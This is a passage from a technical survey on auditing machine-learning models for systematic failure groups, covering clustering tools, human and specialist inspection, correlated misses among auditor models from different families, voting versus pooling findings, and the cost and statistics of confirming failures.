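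A person can improve the clusters with a simple judgement. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) groups images by the part of the picture on which the classifier relied, using heatmaps that highlight the regions contributing most to a prediction. It summarises each group with a synthetic image instead of a phrase. An expert marks whether the classifier relied on the right feature or an irrelevant one in a group, and an algorithm spreads this mark to similar groups. The researchers then add random noise to the highlighted regions in the groups marked as irrelevant and retrain the classifier on the altered images.

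In Waterbirds, this raised average accuracy from 85.7% to 89.6% when the researchers altered only the six groups that experts had marked, and to 90.4% when they also used the marks spread to other groups. The hair-colour classifier was already 98.0% accurate and barely improved. Average accuracy can hide what happened to the rarest combinations, so these figures can't be compared with GEORGE's. Spreading the marks assumes that groups with similar activations have the same problem. Xuan and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for classifiers with many classes, where groups of huskies and penguins may lie far apart even though the classifier is right about both for good reasons.

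Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, used groups of errors to collect similar training images for an object detector trained to find people. They started from eight groups that experts had saved, such as people on boats and people inside vehicles. For each group, they averaged the embeddings of the images, picked the training images closest to that average, and trained the model on those for one more round. For comparison, they also picked training images by how well CLIP matched them with a written description of the group.

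| Extra training | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.754 |
| One more round on the original training data | 0.727 |
| One more round on images close to the groups' embeddings | 0.788 |
| One more round on images that match the groups' descriptions | 0.785 |

Mean average precision is the usual overall score for this kind of model, with 1 as the maximum. Images chosen without descriptions raised this score as much as images chosen with them. Within individual groups, the images chosen with descriptions often helped more, and Yan and colleagues suspect that this is because they were more varied. All eight groups were easy to describe, so the experiment shows that an engineer can skip the description for such groups, but not how well the method would work for groups that nobody can describe. If the researchers calculated these scores on the validation photographs that produced the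 groups, as seems likely, the gains may be smaller on new photographs.

People can also decide, one example at a time, whether an error belongs in a group. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) calls this active slice discovery and illustrates it with two questions to GPT-5. Asked whether London or Montreal is further north, the model wrongly answered Montreal. An algorithm could then suggest another error that may have the same cause, such as GPT-5's answer that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris goes south. A person confirms that this is the same kind of mistake. A small classifier uses the person's answer to predict which errors belong in the group, and it selects the next example to ask about. The person doesn't have to describe the pattern, which here would be that the model treats cold places as northern.

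Zhang, Wald and colleagues tested the idea on a public collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, representing each comment by its activations in the language model Llama 3.1. The small classifier had to learn categories such as comments about women, comments about Christians, or comments that readers had marked with "disagree". Asking about the examples the classifier was least certain of worked better than asking about random ones or a varied selection. For "disagree", the best version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels. A simpler classifier needed a few hundred labels to learn the identity categories, and it hardly improved on "disagree" and "sad" with fewer than 1,000. The researchers suggest that categories whose comments share vocabulary are easier to learn.

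That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how common the category is. If only 14% of the comments belonged to it, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 86%. The answers came from labels already in the dataset, so the experiment didn't test whether people mark membership consistently. Every category also had a name, which probably made consistent labels easier to collect.

The method needs a few starting examples, which could come from a cluster of errors. A person would remove the images that don't belong, and the classifier would search both the errors and the correct predictions for more images like those that remain. The person should not see whether the model was right on each new example, because they may then accept errors more readily than correct predictions, which would reintroduce the selection effect.

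### What happens when people can search for themselves

Some of Johnson and colleagues' participants asked to see more than 20 photographs per group, and one wanted to retrieve other photographs to check a description. The researchers propose tools that show examples that contradict a person's idea, because people tend to look for examples that support it.

*VLSlice* already included such a feature. The tool looks for biases in models that match images with text. A user types a subject, such as "a photo of a person", and a quality to test, such as "a photo of a CEO". The tool takes the images closest to the first phrase, calculates how far each one moves up or down the ranking when the second phrase replaces the first, and clusters images that look similar and move by similar amounts. In the paper's example, a user collects photographs of people with glasses who rank higher for "CEO", all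 of whom look like men. The tool can then show similar-looking groups that move in the opposite direction, in this case women with glasses. Without this comparison, the user would have attributed the effect to glasses alone, when it also depends on gender.

The tool can also plot every image's similarity to the user's group against its change in rank. This offers some protection against the selection effect because the plot includes images that the user never picked. But the search starts from a written query, so a user who doesn't think of testing "CEO" won't find the bias. *VLSlice* reports a study with 22 participants in which users quickly produced varied and coherent groups compared with people who had only a sorted list of images. Participants also judged whether their groups captured a systematic bias, but that measures their opinion, and Johnson and colleagues found that coherence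 didn't predict correctness.

Yan and colleagues gave their tool, VISLIX, to six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance and automated driving. The tool clusters an object detector's errors, using an embedding of each box and its surroundings, and shows the clusters on a map. One participant noticed a dense patch that the algorithm hadn't marked as a group. He selected it and found photographs of people with horses, in which only 32% of the model's detections were correct.

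Another participant used the tool to test a hypothesis, but his result was less reliable. He saw some snow in the images, searched for cars in snow, and saved 13 errors as a new group. The tool reported that 38% of the detections in this group were correct and that the model had found 27% of the cars. These percentages imply that the tool counted only three correct detections.

The low count may come from how the tool searches. It writes explanations only for errors and matches the search phrase against those explanations, so the search can return only errors. A correct detection joins the group only if its embedding lies very close to one of those errors. If the model had found many other cars in snow, but in scenes that looked somewhat different, the tool would have left them out. Snow may well have been a problem for this model, but these percentages can't establish that because the tool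 didn't search correct detections by the same rule.

The written explanations can also mislead people. For one group of errors involving dogs, the tool's explanation was that the model mistook towels and pillows for parts of the dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that towels and pillows hid part of the dog, or that the model had drawn its box around only part of it. Several participants added causes missing from the explanations, including faulty labels. In one group of airport photographs, the model had correctly found a car that the person labelling the data had overlooked. An engineer who accepted the tool's explanation would have tried to fix the model instead of the data.

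All ten machine-learning experts who tried AttributionScanner expressed strong confidence in their findings. They found that on some groups of faces, the hair-colour classifier was 100% accurate but relied on the mouth and eyes instead of the hair. This would be hard to find from a group of errors because there are no errors to cluster yet, although the classifier may fail on faces where those features don't go with the same hair colour. In the Waterbirds case, the experts already knew that the classifier probably relied on backgrounds and pretended not to know, so their success there is weak evidence that the tool helps people discover problems. Their confidence is also weak evidence, since participants in Johnson and colleagues' study wrote many descriptions that fitted a group well but were still wrong.

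The same approach works for text. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features on a model that sorts news articles into four topics. Their tool ranks the features by the model's error rate on the articles in which they occur. The features have no names, so a user reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly to work out what it represents.

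Five doctoral students each explored the model for 30 minutes. They rated the tool 79 out of 100 for usability, but said some features had no clear meaning. They also found features with high error rates where the model's mistakes looked reasonable, and the passages on screen were too short for them to tell whether the model or the label was wrong.

Reading only the strongest passages creates a selection problem here too. One feature's strongest passages were all about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones were about international conflict in general. The tool calculates the error rate from all the articles that contain the feature, even weakly. A user who read only the top of the list would therefore blame nuclear weapons for an error rate that mostly reflects international conflict in general.

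### What specialists add

Johnson and colleagues' participants were all students looking at everyday objects. The researchers expect that people who know a field well, such as clinicians, might describe groups differently and perhaps better.

Medical imaging is the field where this matters most, because its labels are coarse. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, argue that a diagnosis usually covers several visually different conditions that the training labels don't separate. A model can then do well on the diagnosis as a whole and badly on one of these conditions, which is what they call hidden stratification. They describe three ways to measure it:

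- Schema completion, in which specialists add the missing subclasses to the list of labels before testing the model.
- Error auditing, in which a person examines the model's results for patterns.
- Algorithmic measurement, in which a method such as clustering looks for the subclasses.

These methods are similar to language-first auditing, human inspection and caption-free clustering. Schema completion can find only subclasses that the specialists think of, so it shares the main weakness of language-first auditing. But specialists can name many more subclasses than a general captioner can. In their tests, Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, and they report that simple clustering helped to identify some of these subsets.

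A specialist has the clearest advantage when the images in a group are all missing something. A student looking at X-rays in which a model missed a collapsed lung probably won't notice what they have in common, but a radiologist may notice that none of the patients has a chest drain. Some groups have nothing in common that even a specialist could see. For example, in the skin photographs that GEORGE clustered, many of the images in one group came from patients who had needed a biopsy.

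Other failures come from how a machine records the image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that models can get worse because of signal properties that hospital records don't contain. It adds that clustering may miss these too, since training makes networks ignore variations irrelevant to the diagnosis. If an embedding does retain a trace of such a property, clustering may produce a group of X-rays in which a radiologist sees no pattern.

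The engineer should not discard a group of errors just because it has no label. If the model also has a high error rate on the new X-rays most similar to the group, the failure is probably real, and the next things to check are the scanner, its settings and the software that processed the images.

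## Do auditors from different model families miss different things?

An engineer can also run auditors from several model families on the same errors. The benefit depends on how often the auditors miss the same failures. Most measurements of this overlap come from language models that answer questions or check documents, so they are only indirect evidence about image audits.

### What a second auditor adds

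Suppose that two auditors each miss 30% of a model's real failure slices. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the slices. Auditors with *correlated misses* miss the same failures more often than chance would produce. If both have the miss rate *m*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

P(both miss) = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

The term *m*² is the share of problems both auditors would miss if their misses were independent. The other term is the covariance of the two misses, which equals the correlation ρ times *m*(1 − *m*), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. With *m* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6, the result is 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.216. The second auditor therefore reduces the misses from 30% to 21.6%, whereas an independent one would reduce them to 9%. With ρ = 1, the second auditor catches nothing that the first one missed.

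If the miss rates differ, *m*₁*m*₂ replaces *m*², and the square root of *m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂) replaces *m*(1 − *m*). A weak auditor that makes different errors from its partner can then be more useful than a strong one that makes the same errors. For example, if the first auditor misses 30% of the slices and the second independently misses 60%, the pair misses only 18%.

For larger groups, statisticians often calculate an effective number of independent members:

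effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

This formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of *N* independent estimates has 1/*N* of the variance of a single estimate. If every pair has correlation ρ, the fraction is (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N* instead. With ρ = 0.6, five auditors count as about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more auditors can never raise that number above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

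The effective number is exact for averages, such as averaged forecasts, but only a rough guide to a *union*, which keeps every finding that any auditor reports. With more than two auditors, the share that a union misses depends on more than the pairwise correlations. In the table, every auditor misses 30% of the slices, and every pair in the last two columns has a correlation of 0.6.

| Auditors in the union | Missed if misses are independent | Missed if slices range smoothly from easy to hard | Missed if some slices are out of reach for every auditor |
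|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 17.8% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 14.0% | 20.5% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 10.1% | 20.5% |

The last column assumes that no auditor can find 20.5% of the slices and that each auditor independently misses 12% of the rest. In general, if a share *u* is out of reach and each auditor misses a share *q* of the other slices, the union misses

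*u* + (1 − *u*)*q*^*N*

As *N* grows, the second term goes to zero and *u* remains. Adding more auditors won't catch a failure that none of them can express, such as one that depends on a texture without a name. The last two columns are the same for up to two auditors, so a test with only two can't distinguish them.

### Five models auditing the same tasks

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, tested a union on a task close to auditing a model: looking for faults in agent benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for testing AI systems that write and run programs. Each task has an instruction, a reference solution, a scoring script and a software environment. The auditor, a language model, reads all four in one request and reports contradictions between them. In one task, the instruction specified molecules in SMILES, a chemical notation, but the scoring script checked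 for drug names.

The main test used 50 bioinformatics tasks from the BIXBench benchmark. Experts had already revised 17 of these tasks, and the researchers divided the revisions into 24 separate issues. A language model judged whether each finding had the same root cause as a known issue, and the researchers checked the exact matches by hand.

| Auditor | Known issues found, of 24 | Found, including partial matches | Findings reported |
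|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 23 | 114 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 14 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 21 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 19 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 14 | 58 |
| At least one of the five | 20 | 23 | 383 |
| At least three of the five | 11 | 21 | – |

Together, the five models found 20 issues, seven more than the best single model. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about one issue, but they missed four. The average correlation between two models' misses is between 0.20 and 0.25, calculated from the number of issues that at least one, two and three models found. That is well below 0.6, so these auditors did miss different things.

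However, the gain disappears if partial matches count, because Gemini 3.0 Flash alone found as many issues as the union by that measure. The other models mostly helped identify the exact fault where Flash had already flagged a problem. The exact matches also depended on which model judged them. The union scored 20 with one judge, 19 with another and 17 with a third.

The study also doesn't show that the gain came from using different families. The union included two Gemini models and two Claude models, and the researchers didn't compare it with five runs of Opus 4.6, so some of the seven extra issues might have turned up because there were more attempts. Tu and colleagues also ran their method through two coding agents, which explore a benchmark's files themselves. On BIXBench, OpenAI's Codex found 20 of the 24 issues, as many as the five-model union, while Anthropic's Claude Code found 14.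 On a second benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, Claude Code found 10 of 12 defects and Codex found 7. How an auditor works may therefore matter as much as the number of families.

The results for a union of auditors look even better on ScienceAgentBench, where it found 11 of the 12 listed defects, or all 12 when the auditors could also read a program that an agent had written for each task. The list came from the researchers' own audits, and the benchmark's creators then confirmed the defects. A defect that no auditor could see would not be on the list, so finding all 12 doesn't show whether there were others that every auditor missed.

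The models reported different kinds of faults. GPT-5.4 reported seven times that a language model used for scoring would reject valid alternative answers, and no other model reported this. Opus made 20 reports about random variation in results, Sonnet made 10, GPT-5.4 made 6, and the Gemini models made none. Some of these differences may come from what a model tends to report rather than from better detection. For example, of GPT-5.4's 78 findings that matched no known issue, 46 were complaints about scoring without any demonstrated harm.

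### How many false findings the union added

The union contained 383 findings, nearly six times as many as Opus 4.6 reported alone. It included seven more known issues, but for each one an engineer would have had to read 45 more findings, many of them duplicates.

Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 findings that matched no known issue:

| What the finding turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| A complaint about scoring without demonstrated harm | 112 |
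| An objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| A request for information that the task already supplies | 44 |
| A valid clarification that wouldn't affect scores | 44 |
| A contradiction that could change the answer | 24 |

By this count, 248 findings did not identify anything that would change a score. Opus 4.6 alone produced 40 of them, so using all five models added 208.

The 24 contradictions involve five distinct problems, none of which the experts had corrected. In one, the reference solution silently dropped two samples, and all five models reported it. Four models reported five contradictions each and Gemini 3.0 Flash reported four, so each model probably found nearly all five problems. Diversity added little here because the problems were easy for every model to find. No model found that the phrase "frequency ratio" in one question was ambiguous, even counting partial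 matches.

The false findings were quick to dismiss because each one cited the lines it relied on, and sorting them took less than an hour. The five-model audit cost $14.38, and Opus alone cost $5.98. An engineer can filter the findings of an image audit in a similar way, by measuring the model's accuracy on images that fit each phrase. With hundreds of phrases, some will show a drop in accuracy by chance, so the engineer should confirm the drops on new images.

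### Why the developer's name is a weak guide

Language models often give the same wrong answers, so choosing auditors from different developers may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

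Shared origins explain part of this. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was 7 points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. On the smaller one, sharing a company added only 2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in a model's accuracy added about 5. More accurate models agree more on their wrong answers, even if they come from different companies. An engineer who picks the best model from each developer is therefore choosing among the models whose errors are most alike.

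Models from different companies can also make very similar errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the ρ in the formula for joint misses measures whether they are wrong on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Suppose two models each get 30 of 100 questions wrong, share 9 of those questions and give the same wrong answer on 5 of the 9. They agree on 56% of their shared errors, but ρ is zero because chance alone would produce 9 shared errors. Agreement on wrong answers matters most for a vote, where matching wrong answers add up. A union of the two models' findings misses a problem whenever both fail, even if their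 wrong answers differ.

They also found that when one model graded the others' answers, it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It accepted a wrong answer whenever it made the same mistake. An auditor therefore has to differ from the model under audit as well as from the other auditors.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, averaging 0.77. By the formula for the effective number, three models with that average correlation count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

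The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how much the models' mistaken beliefs overlap. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no mistaken belief, because the outcome is the same for both. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects events nobody could predict. A failure slice in an audit is either there or not, so 0.77 is not a good estimate of how auditors' misses correlate.

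### Fact-checking with auditors from two families

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether changing the model family reduces shared errors in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* They gave four models 300 claims, each with a fixed packet of evidence, and asked them to judge each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough information, or subject to conflicting evidence.

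The researchers measured shared errors with *error consistency*, which is 0 when two models' errors coincide as often as expected by chance, given their accuracies, and 1 when both models err on exactly the same claims. It equals ρ when the two models have the same error rate.

| Pair of models | Same family | Error consistency | Claims that both got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B | No | 0.78 | 124 of 296 |
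| Qwen 9B and Qwen 27B | Yes | 0.52 | 88 of 293 |
| Qwen 9B and Gemma 31B | No | 0.51 | 88 of 294 |
| Qwen 27B and Nemotron 30B | No | 0.52 | 132 of 294 |
| Gemma 31B and Nemotron 30B | No | 0.51 | 132 of 295 |
| Qwen 9B and Nemotron 30B | No | 0.28 | 94 of 293 |

Qwen 27B and Gemma, the two models with the most similar errors, came from different families. Each was wrong on about 48% of the claims. They were both wrong on the same 42% of claims, as the formula for joint misses predicts. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 23%.

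The lowest value, 0.28, also comes from a cross-family pair, but it is low partly because the two models differ so much in accuracy. Qwen 9B was right on 186 claims and Nemotron on 99, so their errors can't all coincide, and their error consistency can't exceed about 0.46.

Qwen 27B and Gemma shared errors largely because both tended to answer that there wasn't enough information to decide. One claim named two men who had received prison sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the sentences but didn't give the names. Qwen 9B labeled the claim supported, as the dataset's annotators had, while the two larger models answered that there wasn't enough information. Similarly, two captioners in an image audit may leave out the same detail because both tend to mention only what is certain.

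The researchers also tried a procedure with several roles. Some models propose quotations for or against a claim, and an auditor judges each quotation without knowing which side it is meant to support. Fixed rules then turn the accepted quotations into a verdict, or give no verdict if the auditor accepts none. With Qwen 27B proposing the quotations, they compared a Qwen auditor with a Gemma auditor. Among the claims that Qwen 27B got wrong on its own and on which the procedure reached a verdict, the verdict was wrong on 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 with the Gemma auditor. The difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that using a different family helped.

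The outcome depended mostly on which model was the auditor. Two versions of the procedure with the same auditor reached the same result on 85–95% of the claims, even when different models proposed the quotations. When the proposers stayed the same and the auditor changed to a different size of Qwen, the two versions agreed on 72–75%. Image audits in which several models write hypotheses and one model decides which images fit them could have the same problem, because the deciding model's blind spots affect every hypothesis, whichever model wrote it.

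The study is small, with one run per version. It used compressed models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The models judged evidence they were given, whereas an auditor has to search for problems.

### Why disagreement isn't a good measure of diversity

An engineer could ignore names and choose auditors that often disagree. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, shows why this can go wrong. When two models answer the same questions, the share that both get wrong and the share that only one gets wrong are related:

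average error rate = both wrong + ½ × only one wrong

Disagreement tends to be higher when the auditors are worse. Suppose that two auditors each independently miss 10% of the failures. They disagree on 18% of the failures and both miss 1%. If each misses 50%, they disagree on 50% and both miss 25%, so the pair looks more diverse even though it misses far more failures.

Kim tested this on 356 exam-style questions, using all 31,900 possible groups of two, three or four models from a set of 30. For each group, Kim measured how much a majority vote gained over the best member, then compared that gain with five measures of diversity. The table gives the rank correlations between the gain and three of these measures for groups of three.

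| Measure | Correlation with the vote's gain | Correlation after adjusting for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which at least one of a pair is wrong | −0.65 | +0.34 |
| Questions on which exactly one of a pair is wrong | −0.67 | +0.29 |
| Questions on which both are wrong | −0.45 | −0.43 |

The first measure was almost equivalent to low accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.99 with the group's average error rate. After the adjustment, the links between the vote's gain and both this measure and disagreement reversed. Only shared errors had a stable relationship with the gain, with more shared errors associated with a smaller gain. The shared-error measure is the left side of the formula for joint misses, so an engineer also needs it for a union.

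The link was much weaker on hard questions, with a correlation of around −0.2. This matters for audits because the failures that auditors miss are the hard ones. The questions were also easier than those in the original sample, since Kim kept only those that every model answered readably.

### Keeping every finding or taking a vote

A *majority vote* keeps only the findings that most auditors report. It reduces false alarms but discards failures that only one or two auditors notice. The table shows the trade-off for five independent auditors.

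| What an auditor might report | Chance that one auditor reports it | Chance that the union keeps it | Chance that the vote keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An easy failure | 70% | 99.8% | 84% |
| A hard failure | 30% | 83% | 16% |
| A particular false alarm | 10% | 41% | 1% |

A single auditor finds a hard failure 30% of the time, and the vote finds it less often. The BIXBench results follow the same pattern. A vote found 11 issues, the best single model found 13 and the union found 20.

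Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and found a similar gap. The majority vote scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so adding more models often added votes for the wrong answer. In Kim's study, a vote of three models also beat its best member in only 10% of groups, or 19% when the best member was chosen on separate questions.

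Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. The vote beat the models' average score of 0.746, and only four of the 15 models outscored it. A vote may be a reasonable choice for an engineer who doesn't know which model is best.

The 98.4% is also less impressive than it sounds, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right on 98.7% of the questions. Pooling answers is useful only if there is a way to pick out the right one, which the legal test lacked. In an audit, an engineer can measure accuracy for each finding, so it makes sense to pool all the auditors' findings and test each one instead of filtering them by vote.

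All 15 models failed on five questions, some of which were flawed. One was about the text of a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, so using a different model wouldn't have helped.

### What could make two image auditors differ

Two captioners from different developers may share the part that matters for an audit, the vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers for the language model. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, for example, both use CLIP and share many of its weak spots. An engineer might therefore choose captioners with different vision encoders.

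Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, suggests that models from different families can still miss the same things. The study blurred the part of each image that a question asked about and measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed. On three sets of test questions, six vision-language models barely reacted to between 40% and 97% of the images, depending on the model and the test. They also tended to react weakly to the same images. The rank correlation between two models' reactions averaged 0.51 within a family and 0.37 across families. Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5 had a correlation of 0.45 on one test, despite having different encoders.

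The encoders weren't the main source of the problem, because their output contained information about the blur that mostly had no effect on the models' answers. On 83 images to which Qwen3-VL barely reacted, a simple classifier trained on an encoder's output could tell blurred images from intact ones 72–79% of the time, while the models' top answers changed on only 2–11% of the images. If the same thing happens when models write captions, clustering the encoder's embeddings could keep details that every captioner drops. However, detecting a blur is probably easier than separating images by a particular detail.

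Zhang also shows six images on which Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 all gave the wrong answer with more than 99% confidence. Their errors included denying that visible objects were there and misreading colours. These images show that three auditors can be confidently wrong together, but not how common this is, because Zhang selected them as illustrations. When all three auditors make the same error, a union would miss the detail and a vote would accept the error.

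The captions a model learned from may affect what it misses more than its encoder does. People may rarely mention counts or camera angles in those captions, which would explain why all of Huang and colleagues' captioners did poorly on these details. If so, a captioner from another developer would have the same gaps, and asking the original captioner about such details directly might help more than switching.

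One captioner can supply words that another misses. In the Bias-to-Text comparison, combining the captioners' results would have recovered the word "ocean", which ClipCap left out, but ClipCap's other keywords already revealed the water background. To measure how much combining captioners helps, researchers would have to run the whole search with each captioner and record which slices each one found.

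Giving an auditor different information could reduce shared misses more than changing its family. On ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each found 10 of the 12 defects when they could also read an agent's program, up from 7. On BIXBench, the auditors received only a short summary of the agent's work, and the results were mixed. Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 11 issues to 16, Opus 4.6 fell from 13 to 8, and the combined total of distinct issues went from 20 to 21. To help, the extra material has to contain something relevant that the auditor didn't already have.

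For images, an engineer could give one auditor captions, another enlarged parts of each image, and a third the camera settings. Clustering uses yet another kind of input. Domino is a weak auditor by itself, missing 64% of the planted slices in its own tests. But if its misses were independent of those of a captioner that misses 30%, the two together would miss about 19%. That is slightly better than adding a second captioner that also misses 30% and whose misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's. Whether Domino's misses are independent of a captioner's is unknown, because the benchmarks described earlier report only average scores.

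An engineer can estimate the overlap by planting known failures and counting how many both auditors miss. If each auditor misses 30% of the failures, both miss 13% when the correlation between their misses is 0.2, and 22% when it is 0.6. Reliably distinguishing these two correlations takes about 145 planted failures, so the 24 issues in the BIXBench test give only a rough estimate. Some of the planted failures should be hard to describe, or the test will underestimate *u* and therefore the number of failures that remain unfound.

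## What does each check cost, and when can an audit stop?

Auditors, clustering methods and readers all produce candidate failures quickly. Most of the work in an audit is checking which candidates are real. The engineer also has to decide when to stop looking.

### What each check consumes

The table's figures for diverse auditors come from Tu and colleagues' audit of 50 benchmark tasks, and its figures for human inspection come from Johnson and colleagues' study of photographs.

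| Cost | Diverse auditors | Caption-free clustering | Human inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and compute | $14.38 for five models, against $5.98 for the best single model | One embedding per image; some methods also train a second classifier | $20 per reader |
| Labeled data | The correct answer for each input | The correct answer for each input | The correct answer for each input |
| Access to the model under audit | Predictions | Predictions for Domino, last-layer activations for GEORGE and Spotlight, parameters and training data for influence embeddings | Predictions |
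| Human time | Under an hour to sort 272 findings | None until someone reads the groups | 30–55 minutes for one reader to describe 12 groups |
| False findings to clear | 248 of 383 findings | About one harmless group in 20, with an ordinary significance test | 27% of the testable descriptions of Domino's groups, 65% for random errors |

The five-model audit took under 12 minutes and cost less than paying one reader to describe 12 groups. An image audit may cost more, because a model has to caption thousands of images instead of reading 50 tasks.

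None of the checks needs labels that mark the failure slices, but an engineer does need them to measure exactly what an audit missed. The annotators of GESD, the benchmark from *GH-ESD*, spent 1,500 person-hours on 42 hypotheses, or about 36 per hypothesis, although that included correcting boxes and outlines. Few engineers could spend that much time on an ordinary audit.

### Finding the examples that fit a description

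To test a description such as "broccoli on pizza", an engineer needs examples that fit it. Johnson and colleagues inspected up to 80 photographs per description, which could mean 14,400 inspections for 180 descriptions.

A language model can do this sorting for text. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, which turns a short phrase such as "Muslim" into a yes-or-no question and has a model answer it for every text in a dataset. Sorting 6,000 online comments by one phrase cost between $0.26 and $9.56, depending on the set-up. The more expensive versions include a person who revises the question. Yang and colleagues estimate that crowdworkers would have cost $432.

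SemSlicer was tested on 26 groups of texts whose true members were known. The classifiers under audit did significantly worse on seven of these groups, and SemSlicer's versions of the groups revealed all seven. They also produced one false alarm. A hate-speech classifier was right on 70.6% of the texts about gay people, slightly above its average, but on only 63.8% of the texts SemSlicer put in that group. Sorting mistakes can therefore make a classifier look worse on a group than it is.

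Rare groups were harder to sort. About 2.5% of the comments mentioned men, and for this group no version of SemSlicer scored above 33% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. These results are from 2024, and newer models probably do better.

### How chance produces false findings

Even with perfect sorting, accuracy on a small group is a noisy measurement. If a model is right on 70% of the images in a class, the standard error of its accuracy on 20 of them is

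√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points. A harmless group will therefore look 20 points worse than average now and then.

Suppose a clustering method returns 40 groups on which the model does no worse than elsewhere. If an engineer tests each group at the 5% level, the tests will wrongly flag two on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. *HiBug2*'s method produced 3,666 groups in the GESD comparison, and testing each at the 5% level would have flagged about 183 even if all were harmless.

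The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 40 groups, each one must be significant at the 0.125% level. For a class with a 30% error rate, that raises the threshold from 10 errors in 20 images to 14. The table gives the chance that a group reaches each threshold, assuming the images are new and were not used to form the group.

| True error rate in the group | At least 10 errors in 20 images | At least 14 errors in 20 images | At least 30 errors in 60 images |
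|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (harmless) | 4.8% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 59% | 6% | 55% |
| 70% | 98% | 61% | over 99% |

With 20 images, the correction removes nearly all false alarms but also discards 39% of the severe failures and 94% of the moderate ones, so these go unreported. With 60 images, the corrected test catches almost all of the severe failures and about as many moderate ones as the uncorrected test does with 20 images.

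An engineer can save work by testing in two rounds. Suppose there are 40 harmless groups and five severe failures. Testing all 45 on 20 images each takes 900 images and leaves about seven groups. Testing those on 60 new images each takes another 420, for a total of 1,320, compared with 2,700 for testing all 45 on 60 images each. This saves the most work when a person has to decide which images fit a description. If a slice has only 50 photographs in the whole validation set, there aren't enough for the second round, and the engineer has to collect more or accept a weaker test.

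Removing implausible hypotheses before testing them is risky. For a task that included telling kinds of bear apart, HiBug2 proposed the seemingly irrelevant attribute "is man-made object presented", and the audited model did tend to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the photograph contained something like a zoo's iron fence. HiBug2 therefore removes unnecessary attributes only while it searches for slices, when it can check which ones are associated with errors.

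### Checking that an error is an error

A statistical test can't help if the engineer has counted correct answers as failures. This happens often when a tool generates new test inputs, because changing an input may also change its correct answer.

Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) measured the problem in *VLTEST*. Their tool makes variants of an image, a text or both, and runs them through a vision-language model that answered the original correctly. Any answer that doesn't match the original reference answer counts as a candidate failure. Llama-4-Maverick then judges whether the variant still has the same correct answer as the original, without seeing the tested model's output. In a separate call, it judges whether that output is wrong.

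| Judge's decision | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 121,235 | 81.7% |
| The variant has a different correct answer | 21,961 | 14.8% |
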